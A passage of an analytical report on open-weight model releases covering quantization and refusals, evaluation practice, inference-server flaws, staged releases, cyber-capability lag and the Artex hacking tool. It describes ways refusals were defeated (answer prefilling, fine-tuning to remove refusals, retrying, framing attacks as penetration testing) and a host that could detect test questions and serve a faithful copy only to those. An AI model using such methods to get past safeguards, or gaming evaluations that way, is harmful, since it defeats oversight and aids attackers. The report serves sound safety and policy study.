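Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies on the same prompts. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 percent of 400 prompts designed to defeat its refusals, while its 4-bit copy complied with 35 percent. The copy also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

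Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the original produced harmful content in 18 percent of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24 percent. Human labels, all by Kaya, suggested a larger increase of 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

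Kaya then tested whether random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, would have the same effects. They pushed behaviour in both directions, and their effects averaged out close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The outcome therefore depends on how each weight was rounded, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits. Kaya also found no shift with Q4_K_M, which agrees with Kadadekar's result. That is mildly reassuring, since SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found the format on 48 percent of the publicly reachable Ollama servers it scanned.

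Both studies used small models, and larger ones usually lose less from quantization, so a 2.4-trillion-parameter model may not show the same 68-point drop in refusals. But the studies show that a quality test can't rule out a change in refusals.

vLLM's comparison of the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has exactly this limitation. Besides the competition problems on which the 4-bit version scored higher, it used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 4-bit version scored 90.4 percent and the 8-bit version 89.6 percent. This is decent evidence that compression did not damage the model's arithmetic. But neither test contains a request that the model ought to refuse, so the scores could have come out the same if refusals had halved. They also reveal nothing about how the model handles attempts to trick it, or what it does with tools. Any safety tests that Alibaba ran on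 its own files would need repeating on Inferact's 4-bit version.

### What an evaluator should record

Someone who wants to repeat a safety test, or to know whether it still applies, needs the following details:

- the exact weight files, with a checksum, and who quantized them and by what method
- the inference framework, its version and the type of GPU
- the chat template and the system prompt, both in full
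- the tool-call parser and the tools on offer
- the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the limits on input and answer length
- any filters in front of the model
- the host, if there is one, and the date

The same model can behave differently on two hosts if their templates or answer limits differ. Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's template on Hugging Face after release, so two people who downloaded the same weights a month apart could have had different templates. *BioRefusalAudit* found that safety behaviour seen in testing did not carry over when the model had too few tokens to write its answer.

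The evaluator should also test the original model and the new version on the same prompts and compare their overall refusal rates, because single answers are too unstable. Even with Kaya's 8-bit copies, which had nearly the same overall rates as the originals, the judged outcome changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts.

A retest is due whenever something on the list changes. New weights or a new quantized version call for the full set of safety tests, while a small software update may need only a short set of refusal and tool-use prompts. Hosted models also need regular retests, because a host can change its system without telling anyone. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and tracked hosted models for 64 days. By the end, one of eleven reference services, which offered Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, no longer matched its original fingerprint. Its error rate against its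 own baseline had risen from 1.7 to 7.8 percent. With eleven services, a result this strong would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time, but the researchers saw the same shift on the official service.

Wu and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could recognise test questions and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. New questions make this harder, but don't prevent it if they still look like a test. An evaluator who needs certainty about the weights has to run them independently, but the results then apply to the evaluator's setup, not the host's.

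### Security flaws and open servers

Inference frameworks are also a security risk because they accept requests over a network and handle complicated files. Serious flaws in three widely used programs became public in 2026.

In November, llama.cpp's maintainers fixed a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let an outsider without a password run code on a server. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, notes that it affected only an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. A flaw in vLLM's support for one model, Nemotron-VL, let outsiders use up a server's memory. According to Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, it affected every version from 0.10.2 to 0.24.

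On 25 February, Ollama's maintainers fixed a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, but their release notes did not identify it as a security problem, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Researchers did not disclose the flaw until 10 May, so for more than ten weeks operators had no particular reason to update quickly.

These flaws matter most on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, but it requires no login, so an owner who changes one network setting opens the model to everybody. Estimates of the number of open servers vary widely. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* puts it above 300,000. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 over 293 days, but they saw more than a third of those only once, and about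 23,000 produced most of the activity. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a scan on 10 November. Counts over many months include machines that were open only briefly and may count a home connection again each time its address changes, so the number open at any one moment is probably far below the largest estimates.

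Strangers do find these servers. Rapid7 saw signs of outside access, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses, on 4,209 (55 percent) of the 7,675 servers it examined. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Nearly half the servers in SentinelLABS's scans advertised support for tool calls, which can let a model act on other systems that the owner has connected to it.

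Open servers also weaken one of the few remaining checks on anonymous use of a model. Someone using a stranger's server needs no account with a cloud company or a host, and any logs point to the owner's machine. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of nearly a fifth of the servers, so even finding the owners to warn them can be difficult.

Private operators seem to patch slowly, though there is little direct evidence. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* reports an undated scan in which only about 7 percent of a sample of 4,400 ran the latest version. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because Ollama's maintainers release new versions often and a slightly older one may have no serious flaw.

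Censys has better data on other kinds of server software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 5 to 9 percent of exposed servers running Jenkins, a programming tool, moved to a newer version each month. At that rate, it would take seven months to more than a year for half of them to upgrade. Owners of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded even more slowly until criminals attacked it and the flaws became widely known. By January 2025, after the attacks, 63 percent of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. If owners of model servers behave similarly, fixing a flaw quietly, as Ollama's maintainers did, will leave many servers exposed.

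Operators often have to upgrade to run a new architecture, but those satisfied with an older model have no such incentive. The working configuration for Qwen3.6-27B on Qwen's discussion page fixes vLLM at version 0.23.0, within the range Ferris lists. A server running only Qwen is probably safe from the Nemotron-VL flaw, but anyone who copies the configuration will stay on that version, with any other flaws it has, until they edit the file.

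## How much testing can be done before the weights are public?

Outside evaluators had eleven days to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 between its launch and the publication of its weights. They had two weeks for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. US government testers finished testing its predecessor, GLM-5.2, about three weeks after its weights were published. Developers can test for longer because they have the model first, but few publish a worst-case test of the model without its safeguards.

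### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released a joint report on the model's skill at cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The weights came out four days later, on 27 July, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*. Inference software now often supports a model on the day its weights are released, so testers no longer get extra time while developers add that support.

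One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score depends on how far the model gets from crashing the program towards running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

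The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because there were only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone gives it a way in.

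Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so refusals probably did not lower its scores much. That makes the results a fair measure of what the published model can do, but they don't show what it could do after further training.

The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not explain. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The score still relied on that one benchmark when they updated the assessment on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights became public.

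### Three weeks too late for GLM-5.2

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 more thoroughly because it had the weights. Z.ai published them on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its work 22 days later, on 8 July, and released the results on 17 July. Its testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. They used an 8-bit version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to its own users. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that their setup worked.

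CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science, programming and cyberattacks. It also tests whether instructions hidden in emails or documents can hijack the model, and whether it refuses dangerous requests. The mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

CAISI did not test any version with the trained-in safeguards removed. It describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they measure only what people can get from the model through prompts. Fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals is the main thing outside testers can do with downloaded weights but usually not through a hosted service.

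| When the results arrive | What outsiders can test | What a bad result can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Whatever the developer shares, from a chat service to the weights | The model's training, its safeguards and the decision to launch |
| While the model is only a hosted service | Prompts and tool use, within the limits of the service | The service's filters, and whether and when the developer publishes the weights |
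| After the weights are public | Everything, including fine-tuned and quantized versions | What hosts, repositories and defenders do, and the developer's next model |

Outsiders tend to get full access only when a bad result can no longer stop the release. The Kimi K3 results came out four days before the weights. Moonshot had time to postpone the release, but probably not to retrain such a large model and test it again.

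### Building the version an attacker would want

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

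The researchers first trained the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests held up.

The researchers then trained the model in two dangerous fields, biology and cyberattacks. For biology, it practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions, some of which required finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For cyberattacks, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the researchers kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

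They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking practice made little difference. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks, and gpt-oss failed mostly because it used its time and tools poorly. OpenAI released gpt-oss after the researchers concluded that doing so might add a little to the biological capabilities already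 available but would not significantly advance them.

The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that they didn't train the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

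OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One of these was to do more checks on ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. The decision on whether the model counted as High risk depended heavily on this test, because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which scores stayed below the expert baseline.

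Thinking Machines took a similar approach to Inkling, which it released in July 2026. It tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its response to harmful requests, and its handling of text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
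- FAR.AI tested cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests of dangerous capabilities. The altered versions were no more capable than the other open-weight models it compared them with, and Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

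Inkling had more kinds of outside testing than gpt-oss, but the company published less evidence from the fine-tuning. It describes training the model to comply, but not to get better at biology or hacking. Its account, published about two weeks after the release, gives no scores and doesn't name the models in the comparison.

The effect of that extra training seems to depend on the model. It did little to improve the hacking skills of gpt-oss, which had already had a lot of training in using tools. But according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. That training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 as published, which could not show how much a well-funded team could improve the model by training the same base further. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data and computers,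 and Z.ai may have started from an earlier version of the model than the one it published. Still, the company more than doubled the score in about two months.

Worst-case results also depend on the attacker that testers have in mind, and a state laboratory might succeed where that attacker failed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that testers should specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time in advance. OpenAI specified skill and budget, but Thinking Machines' account specifies neither, so the two studies are hard to compare even though both found little added risk. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

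### When small additions accumulate

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on low marginal risk. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if they can already download an equally capable one. It works less well as a standing rule. Let $C_n$ be the capability of the best open-weight model after $n$ releases, and suppose that developers publish any model that adds no more than $d$ to the previous best. Then

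$$C_n \le C_0 + nd$$

This limit rises with every release. If a dangerous level is 30 points above the current best model and each new model may add five points, six releases can reach it without breaking the rule.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to regularly review whether the cumulative trend should change their release threshold.

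A new model's measured gain depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Z.ai's model card gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in June, July and August 2026, respectively. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 and 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which came out ten weeks before it.

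Small gains are also hard to measure. Some margins of error in OpenAI's study were several points wide, so successive gains of two or three points could each go undetected even as they added up.

A purely marginal rule also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone, because once one company publishes a dangerous model, the others can use it as their baseline. Comparing scores can also miss differences in access, since far more people can run a model that fits on a single graphics card than a much larger one with the same scores. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

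Developers could stop the baseline from moving with every release by adding an absolute limit, or by measuring each release against the best open-weight model from a fixed earlier date. Someone would still have to set the limit, which requires evidence on how test scores relate to real attacks.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted two more weeks for testing and strengthening safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the same delay.

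Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August and that Z.ai missed its announced date. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the other reports, since 28 August is exactly two weeks after the announcement. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), also dates the release to the evening of 28 August and mentions two additional weeks of safety evaluation.

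Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people could use it through Z.ai's service, and the weights came last. They don't give dates for the first two stages.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the partners, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech. In their trials, the model found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 major software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Early access helps defenders if software makers can fix the flaws before attackers get the same tool. Two weeks is a short time to do that, since security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw.

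A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. According to the same article, Z.ai had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, so the weights that people downloaded on 28 August included only the refusal training.

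It is hard to judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card reports high scores on cyberattack tests but no results from the additional safety evaluation. Readers can't tell whether Z.ai changed the model in that time, or what finding would have made it wait longer.

By early September, the Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test covers a particular model, and nobody has to test its derivatives before people use them. Testing them all would be expensive. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning attacks take a lot of computing power and that the field lacks the infrastructure to test thousands of models.

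Thinking Machines has proposed a longer series of stages for future models. A developer would first offer the model to a limited group through its own service, then to the public with monitoring. Before publishing the weights, it could also let users fine-tune the model for their own needs on the developer's machines, where it could watch for misuse and cut people off. Vetted safety researchers could also study the model's inner workings.

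Hosted fine-tuning would show developers how people try to modify the model, which an ordinary chat service can't. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The proposal also allows a model to stop at any stage and never become open-weight, unlike a fixed two-week delay.

The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Without such criteria, each stage of a release can end on schedule regardless of what testers have found.

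### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI links the decision to publish to three levels of risk:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has uncensored or fine-tuned for harm. The developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and should follow up on their effects.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further protections. The developer should restrict or stage access, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering a hosted service while it evaluates a release of the weights.
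- **Red:** The model crosses a limit set for a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release. If the weights are already public, only measures by others remain.

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could absorb the harm. The same model could therefore move from yellow to green as defences improve. Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't rely on monitoring and account bans to make up for a mistake with an open-weight model.

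The green zone is a demanding standard because a developer can't meet it without worst-case testing. However, the framework requires an overall judgement and has no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different zones. It presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access but doesn't specify which zone the model was in or what made it safe to publish after two weeks. Z.AI helped write the framework, so in this example it is assessing its own release.

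The framework also adjusts the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This saves effort on the many small models that pose little danger. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model can be well behind them and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 was significantly below them on cyber tests, yet it completed an attack on a simulated company network.

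Paskov and colleagues also argue that most current evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. Evaluations of most of the 37 model families they reviewed used none of the four practices they propose for "proportional" evaluation. The review covers releases from 2025 to April 2026, so it excludes Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A review by Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but the two are not fully independent because Casper worked on both.

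### Early access for framework teams and safety testers

Developers already share weights before release, mostly with people who help the model run well, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. They could give safety testers the same files at the same time. Inkling came close to this: four frameworks could run it on release day, and four outside organisations had already tested it. Thinking Machines does not say whether those testers had the weights or used only a hosted service.

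Safety tests would be more accurate if testers worked in parallel with the framework teams. A faulty chat template or tool-call parser can make a model look harmless, and the framework teams are the most likely to find such faults. Testers could also check the compressed versions that most people will run, not just the developer's original.

Safety testing can take longer than adding framework support, though. llama.cpp's maintainers merged the Qwen3.5 code six days before the weights came out, while CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 after 22 days, without running a worst-case test. To finish before a release, testers would therefore need the weights several weeks ahead, earlier than many framework teams do. Framework teams may need little or no early access if a model follows a preview or reuses an existing architecture, as GLM-5.3 probably did.

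Every extra copy of unreleased weights could leak, which would end any chance of holding the model back. A developer can reduce this risk by giving testers full access to the model, including fine-tuning, on the developer's own servers. That might also suit a Chinese company that doesn't want to send weights to a British or American agency. But the agency would then have to run its private tests on the company's machines, where the company could see them.

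Coordinated launches also make releases harder to delay. Once chipmakers, hosts and framework teams have prepared for a particular day, a test result has to be more worrying to justify postponing it. The developer can avoid this by choosing the date only after the testers have reported. Moonshot, however, had already scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for the following week by the time the British and American test results came out.

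## How much does early open access add to attack and to defence?

On most independent tests in 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models that were four to eight months old. During that lag, defenders can use the newest closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model where its developer can't monitor it. Attackers already use open-weight models, but nobody has shown how many of their attacks depended on public weights.

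### The lag in cyberattack skills

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen required only a general technical background, and eight required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

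At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall partway because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

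Overall, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek run cost so little because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and DeepSeek charges only a cent or two per million tokens for repeated input. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 on short tasks that both always solved.

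An attacker could therefore try about 45 easy targets with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, so a lower price per run doesn't necessarily mean a lower price per break-in. The developers also charge these prices for their own hosted services, so the comparison doesn't show what public weights add.

### Why the American estimate is longer

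In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners use one set of results to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the model solves the task. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyberattacks, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

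On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The mix of subjects probably explains part of the difference from AISI's figure. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it fitted separate scales for overall ability and cyberattacks. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. On cyberattacks, it matched Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. AISI got the same result for GLM-5.2 on its short cyberattack tasks.

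The choice of tests also affects how capable an open model appears. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models only two months older. CAISI chose its tests, some of them private, before it saw any results. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics competitions, it scored 96 or 97 percent, slightly better than Opus 4.6. Lawfare describes a similar pattern in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, which did well on structured security tasks but less well at finding and exploiting flaws.

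AISI's method also depends on when companies release closed models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a small change in an open-weight model's score could move the estimate by three months. Differences of a month or two between estimates therefore mean little.

### Measurements since the summer

The lag has not clearly changed since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests and finds GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the general lag of Chinese models at four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in finding a short lag.

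AISI published the latest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one network had antivirus software on every machine and its weaker login methods turned off. A successful run cost about $42, and the model did not refuse any requests.

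In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking skill that closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it within months, though the best closed models have also improved since then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but two other models had done so by 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

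| Tester | Open-weight model | Subject | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
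| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | – | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | Mythos 5 | About 4 months to launch, 5 to public weights |

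The danger can grow even if the lag stays at a few months, because the models that anyone can download then improve as quickly as closed models did.

### What day-0 support changes

Faster framework support removes a delay of days or weeks that used to come on top of the capability lag. Let $L$ be the lag, $s$ the support delay, and $f$ the time that defenders need to find a flaw with a closed model and write a fix. The owners of affected systems then have

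$$W = L + s - f$$

days to install the fix before attackers can run a comparable model. The table gives $W$ for a lag of 120 days. The delays of 9 and 77 days are roughly those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (at most) and Qwen3-Next in llama.cpp.

| | No support delay | 9 days | 77 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix ready after 30 days | 90 | 99 | 167 |
| Fix ready after 110 days | 10 | 19 | 87 |

If defenders start early, removing a nine-day support delay leaves owners with 90 days instead of 99. If the fix is ready only near the end of the lag, removing the delay takes away almost half of the time they would have had.

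The lost days matter most to organisations that would have installed the fix in that time. Those that follow the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to patch within hours are safe either way. Organisations that patch very slowly gain little from a few extra days. If 7 percent of them upgraded each month, about the rate that Censys found for exposed Jenkins servers, 80 percent would still have the flaw after 90 days and 79 percent after 99 days.

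Even this probably overstates how much protection slow support once gave. vLLM ran Qwen3-Next on release day, so the 77-day delay affected only people who used llama.cpp, many of them on home machines. The models that score highest on the hacking tests are too big for such machines. Attackers can also use a developer's own service before any framework supports the model, although the developer can then watch them and block their accounts.

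The developer's timetable matters more than delays in third-party support, because a support delay holds up only the users of one program. Moonshot waited until November to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and nobody outside the company could run a private copy in any framework before then.

### Attacks with Artex

In August 2026 a Chinese security engineer published Artex, a program that lets a language model operate hacking tools. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents carry out most of the steps. Artex is meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it too.

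*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to the FBI's text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on the software company ConnectWise, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft linked that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers.

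On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to programs like Artex "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, including closed ones.

Attackers with these programs work faster than people without them, search more thoroughly and can try more targets. But the NCSC also found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their attacks were noisy and so easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The FBI has since warned of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" and published 102 internet addresses linked to them (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated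 cyberattacks'*).

### What cannot be blamed on open weights

The best evidence about which models attackers choose is the FBI's alert. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the copies of Artex that attackers controlled. The FBI says this is because they are capable and cheap, and show no obvious safeguards when the user presents an attack as penetration testing.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its Flash models, but attackers can buy access from DeepSeek or an inference host instead of downloading them. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private and sold the same model at the same price with the same weak refusals, those customers could have attacked in the same way. In reporting the alert, Greig doesn't say how many attackers ran their own copies.

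Artex can also use closed models such as Claude and GPT. Amazon found groups that stole access keys for AI models on a large scale and used them to run the AI that searched for more keys. These groups used other people's accounts with hosted services, so they didn't need public weights.

The timing also suggests that the attack software made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were both public by June, but the NCSC dates the rise to September, the month after Artex came out. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released in July and August, may also have contributed.

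Counts of Artex installations don't measure attacks. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports 1,465 machines with an Artex control page open to the internet, and the FBI cites a later count of more than 1,600. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers, and the counts leave out copies hidden behind firewalls. The developer removed the original code in October, but others had already copied it.

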